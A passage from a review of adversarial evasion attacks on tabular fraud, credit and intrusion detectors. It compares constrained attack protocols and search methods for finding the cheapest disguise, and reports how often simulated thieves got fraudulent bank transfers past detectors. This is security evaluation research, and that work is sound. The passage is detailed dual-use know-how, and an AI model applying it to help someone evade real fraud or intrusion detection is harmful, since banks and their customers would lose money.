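| Sparkov simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 75 | 0.6% | Valid categories, permitted ranges |

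Zeng and colleagues sampled a tenth of each dataset, used 60% of that sample for training and 20% for testing, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The main results come from attacking a small neural network with a white-box version of PGD designed for tabular data. The attack took ten steps within an L-infinity limit of 0.1.

The attack ran under four protocols. The unconstrained protocol let it change any feature within the limit. The filtered protocol took the same altered rows and discarded those that broke a rule. The rule-enforcing protocol repaired the row after every step, for example by replacing the instalment with the value that the formula required. The masked protocol made the same repairs but also prevented changes to features outside the attacker's control.

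They then counted valid flips, meaning altered rows that obeyed the rules and received a different prediction from the original row. The counts below are averages over the three seeds, so they include fractions.

| Dataset and protocol | PR-AUC | Valid flips | Share of flips that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, no attack | 0.308 | – | – |
| Unconstrained | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.1% |
| Filtered afterwards | 0.306 | 3.7 | 100% |
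| Rules enforced | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 73.2% |
| Rules and mask | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 100% |
| IEEE-CIS, no attack | 0.433 | – | – |
| Unconstrained | 0.075 | 0 | 0% |
| Filtered afterwards | 0.433 | 0 | – |
| Rules enforced | 0.079 | 93.7 | 47.4% |
| Rules and mask | 0.412 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Sparkov, no attack | 0.626 | – | – |
| Unconstrained | 0.005 | 0 | 0% |
| Filtered afterwards | 0.626 | 0 | – |
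| Rules enforced | 0.440 | 17.0 | 100% |
| Rules and mask | 0.501 | 13.0 | 100% |

The credit-card data served as a control. It had no rules to check, so PR-AUC fell from 0.683 to 0.598 with or without filtering. The attack flipped no predictions, but the test set contained only about ten frauds, so this result is only weak evidence of robustness.

On the Lending Club data, the attack that ignores the instalment formula produced only 3.7 valid flips after filtering, because its rows hardly ever satisfy the formula by chance and nearly all of them fail the check. The 2,071.0 valid flips with the rules enforced suggest that an attacker who followed the rules could do a great deal. A lender who saw only the filtered result would miss this and think the model was almost immune.

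### Why the mask has opposite effects

Although the mask gives the attacker less control, it raised the number of valid flips on Lending Club from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, mostly because all flips were now valid. If the 2,071.0 valid flips without the mask were 73.2% of all flips (last column of the table), the total was about 2,829, so the mask left the total almost unchanged.

This is probably because the main repair step corrects the instalment but doesn't enforce every other rule. Without a mask, the attack can raise the number of open accounts above the total number of accounts. A mask that freezes both fields prevents this. The attack was almost as effective without access to the frozen fields, so this model must be easy to mislead through the information that borrowers supply.

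The same calculation gives a different result for IEEE-CIS. With the rules enforced, the attack produced about 198 flips, of which 93.7 were valid. The mask reduced the total to 4.3, and PR-AUC recovered to 0.412, close to its level without an attack. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the payment model relies mostly on features the attacker can't change. They argue that what matters is the overlap between the features a model relies on and those an attacker can change.

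The 4.3 flips on IEEE-CIS cover only changes to numeric fields, because the benchmark's repair step undoes any change of category. After each step, the program sets the largest value in a group of category columns to 1 and the rest to 0. A limit of 0.1 is too small to make another card type the largest, so the repair always restores the original one. Kireev and colleagues treated a new card type, email domain or device as a cheap and realistic change on this same dataset, so a real thief might do better than the benchmark result.

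The flip counts also don't measure missed fraud. A flip is any changed prediction, so a legitimate payment the model wrongly flags after the attack counts as much as a fraud it lets through. The Lending Club test set held about 26,800 loans, of which about 5,400 ended in default. The 2,832.3 flips may include loans from both groups, so they can't be used to calculate an attack success rate. The counts don't measure what the changes would cost either, because the budget is a distance and not a sum of money.

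The Lending Club model was also weak before the attack. Random guessing would give a PR-AUC of 0.20 on data with 20% defaults, and the model scored only 0.308. Under attack, its score fell to 0.105, which is worse than random guessing.

For tree ensembles, FraudBench has only unconstrained and filtered results from Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and needs no gradient. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC under the unconstrained attack, at 0.109, and XGBoost had the lowest, at 0.037. After filtering, XGBoost had the highest, at 0.548, and the neural network had the lowest, at 0.432. But the neural network scores almost the same without an attack, so the ranking after filtering probably reflects ordinary performance, not robustness. It is still unknown how XGBoost would perform against an attacker who keeps to the allowed changes.

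### Do the rules themselves protect a detector?

If most altered rows break a rule, network protocols might provide some protection without any special defence. Two papers led by Ryan Sheatsley reached opposite conclusions on whether they do.

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* that the rules network traffic must follow give detectors little protection. They extracted such rules, including which services run over which protocols, from two traffic benchmarks. Their attack changed one influential feature at a time and adjusted the related fields whenever a change would break a rule. Against one neural network trained on NSL-KDD, a benchmark that goes back to 1999, it made at least 99% of the inputs in each attack class look benign, changing about four of 123 columns on average.

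The detector was already weak, classifying 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious test inputs (39%) as benign before any were altered. The attack success rate covers only the other 3,884.

The researchers also restricted the attacker to random subsets of the 41 original features. The success rate began to fall noticeably once the attacker controlled only about 12 features, and with five it was still slightly below 50%. Because the subsets were random, this doesn't show what would happen if a defender kept the attacker from changing the most useful features.

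A year later, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, found that rules help substantially. They used an algorithm that starts with a large set of possible rules and deletes each one that a real record breaks. For example, if every record of SSH, a remote-login service, uses TCP, the algorithm keeps the rule that SSH requires TCP. It kept 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD and 1,995 for a dataset of phishing websites.

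Up to 82% of the examples that PGD produced broke these rules. The researchers tried to repair them by changing up to a fifth of the features, and counted any they couldn't repair as correctly classified. The largest gain was on the phishing data, where enforcing the rules raised the model's accuracy by 34%.

The papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. PGD changes many features at once, so it has many chances to break a domain rule. The 2021 paper also tested an attack that changes one feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of that attack's examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% of PGD's, and the repair step almost always succeeded. Domain rules are therefore a serious obstacle to attacks that make small changes to every field, but a much smaller one to attacks that make large changes to a few fields.

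Neither paper replayed altered traffic to see whether it still did any damage. In the 2020 paper, the most common changes included setting the service to IRC, a chat protocol, because IRC traffic in the dataset was mostly benign. The resulting row may be valid, but an attacker who wants to overload a web server gains nothing by sending chat traffic. The 2021 paper kept each feature within the range seen for the same type of attack, which is a better but still indirect check.

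A defender who blocked everything that broke a learned rule would also block some genuine traffic. Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from the NSL-KDD training data and found that 1.7% of unaltered test records broke them. That is a high rate for a filter in a system whose operators aim for false alarms on about 1% of legitimate traffic.

### Validity checks in recent network research

More recent papers check validity more often, but usually after the attack. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) ran seven standard attacks on NSL-KDD and found that up to 80.3% of the resulting examples were invalid. Removing the invalid examples reduced the measured severity of most attacks by 52.49% to 99.84%. When the paper used a convolutional network to plan the changes, four of the seven attacks, including FGSM and PGD, produced no valid examples.

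They take this as a sign that more complex models are more robust. FraudBench suggests that the filter may instead have measured how often the attacks broke the rules by accident, since all seven ignored the rules while they ran. An attack that followed the rules from the start might succeed against the same network.

Grini and colleagues criticise earlier work for neglecting numerical relationships, but the filter they publish checks yes-or-no fields and whether the service and flags match the protocol. It does not test whether the duration, byte counts and packet counts agree with one another, so the true share of invalid rows could be higher than 80.3%.

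An attack can keep traffic features consistent by choosing a few basic quantities and calculating the rest from them. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this with five features: the packet and byte totals in each direction, and the duration. If the attack raises the forward bytes from 1,000 to 1,500 and the forward packets from 10 to 12, the mean forward packet size has to become 125 bytes. The resulting numbers are consistent, but the attacker may not control the traffic coming back.

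Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, prefer to give unrealistic examples less weight. Their tool, AURORA, measures how far each altered row has moved and compares this distance with a threshold based on the dataset. A row within the threshold counts in full, and a row at twice the threshold counts for a tenth. Invalid categories add to the distance only if the row has already passed the threshold. Based on that description, a row with two card types could count as a full success if it stayed within the threshold, and a large but feasible change would lose weight.

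### What an attacker can reach in a live system

These experiments mostly assume that the attacker knows the model and can test changes against it. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) examines how much of this knowledge and access an attacker could get in practice. It considers an attacker who already controls a machine inside the organisation's network and wants to stay unnoticed, and it divides the system into five elements that this attacker might have some power over.

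| Element | What it would offer the attacker | How realistic access is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A way to build a similar detector, or to poison this one | Unlikely, because the data sit on protected machines or with a vendor |
| Feature set | Knowledge of which properties of the traffic to change | Partial knowledge is realistic, full knowledge is not |
| Trained model | The exact boundary between benign and malicious | Very unlikely |
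| Feedback | The chance to test changes and improve them | Limited at best |
| Depth of manipulation | Control over real traffic or over the feature row | Traffic is realistic, the row is not |

An attacker can realistically know some of a detector's features because detectors have a lot in common. For example, an experienced attacker can guess that a flow-based detector uses duration and byte counts. Editing the feature row directly would require control of the detector, and an attacker with that control would not need subtle changes.

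Feedback is harder to get than many researchers assume in their experiments. An intrusion detector sends its alerts to administrators, not to the person who triggered them. An attacker can learn something when another system automatically blocks flagged traffic, but only if they know the two systems are connected. Access to the detector's logs would also work. The attacker could also buy the same commercial product and test it privately, but that costs money, and the copy may have different settings from the one in use.

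Each test also adds suspicious traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues expect a careful attacker to spread queries over days or weeks, which makes the campaign longer and more expensive.

On this account, the most realistic attacker alters real traffic and knows some of the features, but has no feedback and no access to the training data. Such an attacker can still evade detection some of the time. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward that fits this profile, in which changes to packet contents lowered the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%. The attack therefore succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with more than 95% in white-box experiments.

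Attackers benefit greatly from being able to test their changes against the detector. In another experiment, a learning program that could do this added redundant data to botnet packets and evaded detection in almost 80% of cases after only dozens of queries. In a third case, researchers lowered one page's score from 0.99 to 0.45 on the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, which anyone could install and test pages on without limit. An organisation that keeps its detector on a protected server denies attackers this kind of access.

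### Is evasion of live intrusion detectors practical?

elShehaby and Matrawy go further and argue that evasion of live intrusion detectors remains impractical. They reviewed research published since 2022 and drew an attack tree, a diagram of everything an attacker would need. One branch requires access to the feature row, which outsiders don't have. The other requires changes to packets that keep the connection working, preserve the attack and produce the right features after processing, side effects included. The attacker also needs to know what the model looks for, and regular retraining can make that knowledge out of date.

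They found three approaches that avoid at least some of these obstacles, but each has a weakness. The simplest is to make random changes without feedback. Apruzzese and other colleagues tested this in 2024 by adding 1 to 100 random bytes to packets. An attacker needs no knowledge of the model to do this, but some changes have no significant effect, and others make the traffic easier to detect.

An attacker can also infer the detector's behaviour from indirect signals. Ennaji and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, use such signals to find sensitive features without direct access to the system. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, the signals include response times, processor use and dropped packets. These also vary with network load and hardware, so an attacker may mistake the effects of a busy server for a reaction to the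 altered traffic. Collecting enough observations takes time, and administrators may notice the intruder meanwhile.

The remaining approach relies on a surrogate model. In work by Debicha and colleagues, the attacker trains one on captured traffic and changes the duration, packet count and byte count of botnet connections. elShehaby and Matrawy object that the experiment gave the attacker half of the target's training data. An intruder who records traffic from a few infected machines would have much less data and would have to label it.

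Attacks that change traffic as the attacker sends it support the other side of the dispute. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* reviews one that predicts the features of a flow still in progress and uses a learning program to choose the next packet change from a defined set. It achieved at least 64.2% evasion on most of the classifiers tested. The same review covers an attack that alters packet timing and injects extra packets. The attacker in that case knows how the detector computes features but doesn't know the model itself.

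These attacks show that feature changes can be turned into packets, but they leave open whether an attacker would know enough about the detector to do it. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an attacker who knows exactly how the detector computes its features no longer counts as black-box, and Apruzzese and colleagues also consider complete knowledge of the features unrealistic.

"Impractical" is therefore too strong for simple changes to real traffic, which need little skill and sometimes work. It fairly describes the white-box attacks that achieve the highest success rates, at least for an outsider facing a well-protected detector. elShehaby and Matrawy accept that the three approaches could be "lethal" despite their weaknesses. Researchers could test this more decisively by attacking a deployed detector whose features they had to guess, then checking that the altered traffic still did its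 damage. elShehaby and Matrawy note that existing studies rarely evaluate this damage thoroughly.

Many of the obstacles to evading an intrusion detector don't apply to payment fraud. A card thief usually learns at once whether a payment went through, while an intruder may never learn whether a flow raised an alert. The thief also chooses the amount, the shop and often the device directly, whereas an intruder has to work out which packets would produce the desired feature values. Failed attempts still cost the thief money, but a bank that assumes its fraud model is as hard to probe as an intrusion detector would underestimate the risk.

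## How is the cheapest successful evasion found?

An evaluator who uses a weak search method will overstate the minimum cost of evasion, so researchers compare search methods on public benchmarks, using detectors they trained themselves.

The success rate depended heavily on the search method in a test by Silva and colleagues. They trained one intrusion detector, an ensemble of boosted trees with four input features, and used four searches to make 737 malicious flows look benign. ZOO succeeded with none of them, Boundary Attack with 12%, HopSkipJump with 48% and A2PM with 85%. ZOO estimates a gradient by changing each feature slightly and comparing scores. Such small changes rarely alter a tree's score, so ZOO probably had no gradient to follow. A2PM, which alters values according to patterns in the data, was also the fastest, taking 0.16 seconds, compared with 163 for HopSkipJump and 385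 for Boundary Attack.

The AURORA tool also rates robustness from 0 to 100. The detector scored 65, which counts as robust, when AURORA averaged over the searches, but only 13, which counts as not robust, when it considered just the most effective ones. The lower score is more relevant to security because an attacker needs only one method that works.

### Evasion as a route through a graph

Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, treat evasion as a route-finding problem on a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each node is a feasible input, and each edge is a change the attacker can make, weighted by its cost. In the version that Kireev and colleagues apply to fraud, each edge changes one feature. The attacker starts at the original payment, and the total cost of altering it is the sum of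 the weights along the route. The cheapest successful evasion is at the end of the lowest-cost route to a node that the detector accepts.

The graph also encodes the limits on what the attacker can do. It has no nodes for rows that break a domain rule and no edges that alter a field the attacker can't change. One edge can represent an action that changes several features, such as buying a new email address and a new device together at a discount.

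Numeric features have to be limited to a grid of values, since a graph can't have a node for every possible amount. A coarse grid makes the search faster, but it can miss cheaper evasions. Suppose a detector passes a $220 payment once the thief lowers it to $190. If the grid moves in steps of $50, the first amount that passes is $170, so the thief appears to need to give up $50 when $30 would be enough.

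### Uniform-cost search

Uniform-cost search keeps a list of inputs it has reached but not tested, and always tests the cheapest one next. If the detector flags that input, the search adds to the list every new input one change away from it.

The attacker must lower the hypothetical payment's score from 0.95 to 0.5 or below. A new email domain ($1) lowers the score by 0.30, a new device ($20) by 0.25, and a new card type ($30) by 0.40.

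| Test | Changes made | Cost | Score | Verdict | Added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $0 | 0.95 | Flagged | Email ($1), device ($20), card ($30) |
| 2 | Email | $1 | 0.65 | Flagged | Email and device ($21), email and card ($31) |
| 3 | Device | $20 | 0.70 | Flagged | Device and card ($50) |
| 4 | Email and device | $21 | 0.40 | Passes | Search ends |

The first input to pass is the cheapest, because the search has already tested everything that costs less. This depends on testing inputs in order of cost. After the second test, the list already held two disguises that would pass, and a search that stopped at the first one it found might have returned the $31 pair.

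Uniform-cost search works on any detector and needs only its decisions, not its scores, but the graph can be too large to search quickly. Three yes-or-no features give eight possible inputs, while ten features with 20 values each give about 10 trillion. Testing them all at a million a second would take almost four months.

The search can still be fast if low-cost disguises exist. Allagan and colleagues ran it on phishing pages described by 30 features with three values each, which allow about 200 trillion combinations. They permitted only changes that made a page look more legitimate and stopped at a total cost of 18 units. The search took a median of 0.3 seconds per page. It finds the lowest-cost disguise available to an attacker limited to those changes. An attacker who can make only a few queries may never find that disguise and would then have to use one with a higher cost.

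A related method, A*, can test fewer inputs by estimating how much more the attacker must spend from each one. If the estimate is never too high, A* still finds the cheapest disguise. In the example, no change lowers the score by more than 0.30 per dollar, and the payment's score has to fall by 0.45, so the thief must spend at least $1.50. That estimate is too low to save any tests. But when Kulynych and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model that detects Twitter bots, A* examined up to 32 times fewer inputs than uniform-cost search. Such estimates are easy to calculate for linear models but take much more computation for neural networks.

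They also multiplied the estimate by five, which made the search about a thousand times faster but guaranteed only that the disguise would cost no more than five times the minimum. In their basic test, every disguise this search found was still the cheapest. A search guided by random numbers found disguises that cost up to 11 times the minimum.

### Greedy search

Kireev and colleagues use a simpler method for most of their experiments. At each step, it looks at every input one change away and picks the one with the greatest improvement in score per unit of cost:

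(f(x) − f(x′)) / c(x, x′)

Here f is the fraud score, x is the current input, and x′ is the input after one more change. The search keeps only the best candidate.

For the invented payment, changing the email domain lowers the score by 0.30 per dollar, changing the card type by 0.0133 and changing the device by 0.0125. The search changes the email domain first, which lowers the score to 0.65. It then changes the card type, since that lowers the score slightly more per dollar than changing the device, and the payment gets through with a score of 0.25. The total cost is $31, which is 1.48 times the true minimum of $21.

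The error occurs because the formula counts reductions that the thief doesn't need. After the email change, the payment's score only had to fall by another 0.15. Changing either the card type or the device would lower it by more than that, and changing the device is $10 cheaper.

Capping the budget can correct the greedy search's mistake. With a cap of $25, the search can't add the card type after the email domain, so it takes the device and reaches the $21 optimum. An evaluator could therefore repeat a greedy search with a cap just below the price of the last disguise it found. A cheaper disguise may still exist even if the repeated search fails.

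### How far greedy search is from the optimum

Kireev and colleagues compared the cost of evasions found by greedy search with the minimum possible cost, using the IEEE-CIS payment data. Against TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data, the greedy evasions cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Across logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet, the average was 1.80 times the minimum, but the median was 1, so at least half the evasions were as cheap as possible. Some outliers cost more than 100 times the minimum.

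Their prices, $20 for a card type and $0.10 for a device, show how an outlier of this size could arise. Suppose a payment scores 0.501, just above the threshold, and a new device would lower the score by 0.002 while a new card type would lower it by 0.45. The device alone would get the payment through, but greedy search would choose the card because it lowers the score by 0.0225 per dollar, against 0.02 for the device. The attacker would then pay 200 times the minimum. For payments just above the threshold, an evaluator should therefore also check whether any single cheap change is enough.

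Keeping the best 10 or 100 candidates at each step, instead of one, took longer and left the success rate the same to the nearest percentage point. The formula for ranking candidates made more difference. With no limit on spending, the greedy method succeeded in 68.2% of cases, averaged over the three models, while a variant that ranked candidates by their new score instead of the improvement succeeded in 53.8%. The same variant succeeded in 55.5% of cases with a $30 limit. Any evasion possible within that limit is also possible without it, so the variant's unlimited search must have missed some evasions that existed.

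Greedy search works on any detector that reveals its score. Because it tests only one change at a time, it can miss changes that work only in combination. For example, a decision tree may lower its score only if the email domain and the device both change, so neither change appears useful when tested alone.

Kireev and colleagues also compared greedy search with PGD, which they adapted to use prices and handle categories. They made this comparison only on TabNet, because PGD needs a gradient. Greedy search succeeded more often and at lower cost under every budget, even when PGD had 1,000 steps. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't be entirely equal, since earlier gradient attacks used different cost models. The IEEE-CIS test also favours a method that tries values one by one, because the attacker could change only three fields, all of them categorical.

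### Gradient search that follows the rules

A gradient is more useful when an attacker can change many numeric features, because it gives a direction for all of them at once. But ordinary gradient attacks ignore domain rules. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) ran PGD, a gradient attack, against a neural network on 389 botnet examples. The network misclassified every altered example, but each one broke at least one rule. When a mathematical solver changed the examples to satisfy the rules, the network detected them again.

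They therefore built the rules into the attack, so that it maximises

L(x′, y) − Σ penalty(x′, rule)

where L is the model's loss and each penalty measures how badly x′ breaks a rule. If a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts, a row with 12 open accounts and 10 in total gets a penalty of 2, before any rescaling. A row that obeys every rule gets no penalty.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) improved this method in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* and called the result CAPGD. After each step, CAPGD recalculates any field that follows from the others, such as a loan instalment. It begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. Each step also keeps some of the direction of the previous one. CAPGD makes two attempts, one from the original input and one from a random point nearby.

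On Lending Club data, one network correctly rejected 68.3% of the risky loans. The earlier attack left that figure unchanged, but with these changes, CAPGD reduced it to 0.2%.

CAPGD applies to neural networks and other models with a usable gradient, but not to tree ensembles. Zeng and colleagues, who used it for FraudBench's white-box tests, do not treat its results on XGBoost as evidence of robustness. It can also fail on neural networks. On botnet traffic with 360 rules linking the features, it did not lower the detection rate of any of the five networks tested.

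### Evolutionary search

MOEVA, the other attack in the 2021 paper, needs the detector's score but no gradient. It begins with many copies of the original input, which already satisfies the rules. In each generation, it combines pairs of candidates and randomly alters their mutable features. It then compares the candidates on the detector's score, the distance from the original and the total penalty for broken rules, with lower values being better on all three. A candidate can survive if no other beats it on all three, so an input that breaks a rule slightly may stay long enough for a later generation to fix it.

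On the botnet data, where PGD had failed, MOEVA found valid evasions for all 389 examples. It also works against tree ensembles, but less often. Against random forests, it evaded detection in 41.5% of cases on the loan data and 5.4% on the botnet data.

A low figure like the 5.4% may partly reflect how long the search ran. In the 2024 experiments, a neural network called RLN still detected 94.0% of botnet flows after 100 rounds of MOEVA. It detected fewer than 40% after 200 rounds and none after 1,000. Two other networks withstood even the longest search, and an evaluator who stopped at 100 rounds could not have told RLN from them.

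Because CAPGD is fast and MOEVA is thorough, Simonetto and colleagues combined them in the constrained adaptive attack (CAA), which runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA on the inputs for which CAPGD found no successful evasion. The table shows detection rates under each attack for some of their 20 combinations of dataset and network. BF* is a graph search based on the work of Kulynych, Kireev and their colleagues.

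| Data and network | No attack | CAPGD | BF* | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 93.2% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 52.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

CAA was at least as strong as every other attack in 19 of the 20 combinations. The exception was STG on the loan data, where BF* did slightly better. Running CAPGD first also saved time. On the phishing data, CAA took 17 seconds against TabTransformer, compared with 75 for MOEVA alone.

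Graph search mostly did badly here, although it had beaten PGD in Kireev and colleagues' tests. The difference is probably due to the data, because BF* ignores rules that link features, and they had deliberately avoided features that depend on one another. Graph search suits data with a few categorical fields and known prices, while CAA suits data with many numeric fields bound by rules.

CAA limits the distance between the original and altered inputs rather than the attacker's spending, so it doesn't directly find the cheapest evasion. To find the minimum cost, an evaluator would have to measure changes by price instead of distance, then lower the limit until the attack failed.

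### Searching with scores or decisions alone

MOEVA and greedy search can treat the detector as a black box that returns scores. Zaro used an even simpler method, modeled on the SimBA attack. It goes through the mutable features in random order, tries raising and lowering each by the full budget, and keeps any change that reduces the score. With 42 mutable features and two passes, it needs at most 168 trials per flow.

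This simple search did slightly better than white-box PGD against a convolutional network, which detected 18.7% of flows under SimBA and 22.0% under PGD at the largest budget. The difference may not be real, because Zaro ran SimBA on a smaller sample that gave more weight to rare attack types, on which the neural networks were least robust. Even so, an operator can't rely on hiding the model's internals if attackers can see its scores.

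SimBA also works on tree ensembles, but it can miss values that would evade detection. Suppose a tree gives a low score only to flows with 100 to 120 packets, and an attacker starts at 80 packets and can change the count by up to 50. SimBA tries only 30 and 130, so it misses the low-scoring range. To check for this, Zaro added a search that reads the split points from the trees and tries values on either side of each. The search found hardly any more evasions, and an exact solver that also considered changes to several features at once confirmed that there were few to find.

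Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump need only the detector's decisions. They start from an input that passes and move it towards the original malicious input, while making sure that the detector still accepts it. They work on any detector, but they use many queries and handle categorical features poorly. In Silva and colleagues' test, the original version of HopSkipJump made all 737 malicious flows look benign to the detector, partly by putting values as high as 247,739 in columns that can hold only 0 or 1. A version that repairs the categories after the search has finished had a 48% success rate. Some repaired flows no longer evade detection, so a search that made repairs along the way might do better.

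Black-box attacks can differ greatly in their effect. In FraudBench, XGBoost kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 on the credit-card data under Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump. Square Attack's changes were limited to 0.1, while HopSkipJump looks for the smallest change that works, however large. The lower figure may reflect larger changes rather than a better search. Zeng and colleagues use HopSkipJump only as a partial check because it takes so long to run.

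### Planning on a surrogate model

An attacker who can't query the detector freely can search for an evasion on a surrogate model instead, even one of a different type. An evasion that works on the surrogate may still fail on the real detector.

Kulynych and colleagues found the cheapest disguises for bot accounts against their logistic regression model, then tried them on four other models trained on the same data. The disguises fooled two neural networks in 38% and 49% of cases, and boosted trees in 74%. When the disguises had to make the logistic regression model at least 75% confident that the account was human, the success rate rose to between 84% and 100%, and the average number of changes rose from 2.2 to 3.9. These rates come from only 41 bot accounts, and a real attacker would seldom have the detector's own training data.

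An attacker who doesn't know the detector exactly therefore has a reason to pay more than the minimal evasion cost found on a surrogate. Suppose the thief plans the invented payment on a surrogate whose scores are 0.15 too low. The $21 disguise scores 0.40 on the surrogate but 0.55 on the real detector, which flags it. The $31 disguise from the greedy search scores 0.25 on the surrogate and 0.40 on the real detector, so it passes.

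Surrogates can also miss weaknesses that only the real detector has. When Zaro computed PGD attacks on a separate network and transferred them to the convolutional one, the convolutional network detected 75.8% of flows, compared with 22.0% when the attacks were computed on it directly. An evaluation that used only the surrogate would have greatly overstated the detector's robustness.

Dyrmishi and colleagues describe hybrid attacks that reduce this problem. The attacker plans a disguise on a surrogate, then refines it using feedback from the real detector. A few queries may be enough to correct a disguise that nearly works.

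## How far does detection fall in fraud detectors?

Published estimates range from a drop in detection of about ten percentage points to complete evasion. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers let the attacker control and how they count successful attacks.

### Bank transfers planned on a surrogate

The most detailed test on real bank data appears in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020), which used two sets of online transfers from the same bank, 548,833 from 2012–13 and 470,801 from 2014–15. Both sets contained only legitimate transfers, so the team worked with banking experts to add synthetic frauds that imitated phishing and banking malware, at about 1% of the total. They trained six detectors on the 2014–15 data and attacked them in its final month. Each detector flagged the 1% of transfers with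 the highest scores, roughly as many as the bank's staff could inspect.

The simulated attacker has taken over a customer's account and chooses only the amount and time of each transfer. Most of the detectors' features are counts, totals and averages of the customer's payments over periods such as a week or a month. The attacker therefore needs the customer's recent history, which malware could collect, to work out how a new transfer would change these features. The attacker tests each transfer on a random forest, the surrogate model, and submits only those it passes.

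Each attack consisted of 1,600 planned frauds, divided in one of three ways: 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 customers, 10 of €10,000 from each of 160, or 5 of €15,000 from each of 320. The table gives the results for a black-box attacker who trained the surrogate on the older dataset and had one month of each victim's history. The evasion rate is the share of submitted transfers that the detector let through.

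| Detector | Detection rate on ordinary synthetic frauds | Evasion, 20 × €2,500 | Evasion, 10 × €10,000 | Evasion, 5 × €15,000 | Stolen, 5 × €15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 63% | 60% | 62% | €8.1 million |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85% | 89% | 88% | €14.0 million |
| XGBoost | 93.6% | 80% | 84% | 87% | €13.4 million |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 100% | 99% | 98% | €16.2 million |
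| Active learning | 89.7% | 54% | 71% | 84% | €11.8 million |
| Banksealer | 11.5% | 95% | 81% | 75% | €11.7 million |

The active-learning detector combines an autoencoder with a random forest that learns from analysts' feedback. Banksealer, the system the bank used, builds a profile of each customer.

The evasion rate, unlike the attack success rate, includes frauds that the detector would have missed anyway. Logistic regression caught fewer than half of the ordinary synthetic frauds, so its detection rate fell by less than its 98–100% evasion rate suggests. Banksealer caught only 11.5% of the ordinary frauds but 25% of the €15,000 transfers, perhaps because large transfers look more suspicious. Carminati and colleagues attribute its low initial detection rate to settings the bank's analysts had chosen, which mainly treated foreign transactions as suspicious.

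The evasion rate can also exceed the share of money that gets through. In the plan with 20 transfers per victim, the surrogate passed 58.5% of the 1,600 planned frauds, so the attacker submitted 936. At an evasion rate of 63%, about 590 of these would succeed, but the reported loss of €650,507 for the random forest equals only 260 transfers, or 28% of those submitted. Part of the gap may arise because the evasion rate is averaged over victims, so a victim with two submitted transfers counts as much as one with 20.

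A bank needs only one alert to start investigating an account. In that same plan, the active-learning detector let 54% of transfers through but flagged at least one for every victim. The random forest flagged at least one for 93% of victims, and for 68% when the attacker instead made five larger transfers. A bank that freezes an account at the first alert can therefore stop many attacks before they finish, though it has fewer chances to do so when the fraudster makes fewer transfers.

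### What extra knowledge gained the attacker

Carminati and colleagues repeated the attack with better-informed attackers. One had the detector's training data, and another knew how the detector computed its features. Against the random forest, the first evaded detection 57–59% of the time and the second 52–65%, compared with 60–63% for the black-box attacker. Evasion of the neural network stayed between 85% and 93% throughout. The lowest figure was 45%, for the active-learning detector against an attacker who had its training data, which is below the range of 60% to 100% that the researchers give in their summary.

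The white-box attacker, who had full knowledge of the detector, was certain to achieve 100% evasion because the surrogate was an exact copy of the detector and the attacker submitted only transfers that the copy passed. The share of planned transfers that passed is more informative: 31–39% for the random forest and 97–99.5% for logistic regression. Against the random forest, the attacker therefore had to give up about two-thirds of the transfers to avoid alerts. In the plan with €15,000 transfers, the white-box attacker stole €7.7 million from the bank protected by the random forest, slightly less than the black-box attacker's €8.1 million.

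Even the black-box attacker had a month of the victim's payments, so the experiment doesn't show how well an attacker would do without them.

Carminati and colleagues also tested an insider who uses gradient attacks to edit feature rows directly. The most successful attack evaded a neural network in 99.3% of cases, but only 16.1% of its altered rows got past a random forest trained on the same data. The attack also required large changes to the rows, and many of the altered rows might not correspond to any real transfer.

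The study is also limited because all its frauds were synthetic and both datasets came from one bank. The researchers excluded customers with fewer than five transactions, for whom a detector has little history to use. They also doubt that many criminals could carry out the attack, because banks guard their data closely and the risk of an alert is high.

### Loan applications and a production system

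Cartella and colleagues tested XGBoost on German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications, and treated the 300 risky ones as frauds. At a threshold of 0.192, the model caught 82 of the risky applications in the test set (91%), but it also flagged about half of the good ones.

Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO failed on all 82 cases when set to the usual threshold of 0.5. With the real threshold, all three succeeded on every case, and they still did after the researchers enforced valid values and froze four fields, including age and credit history.

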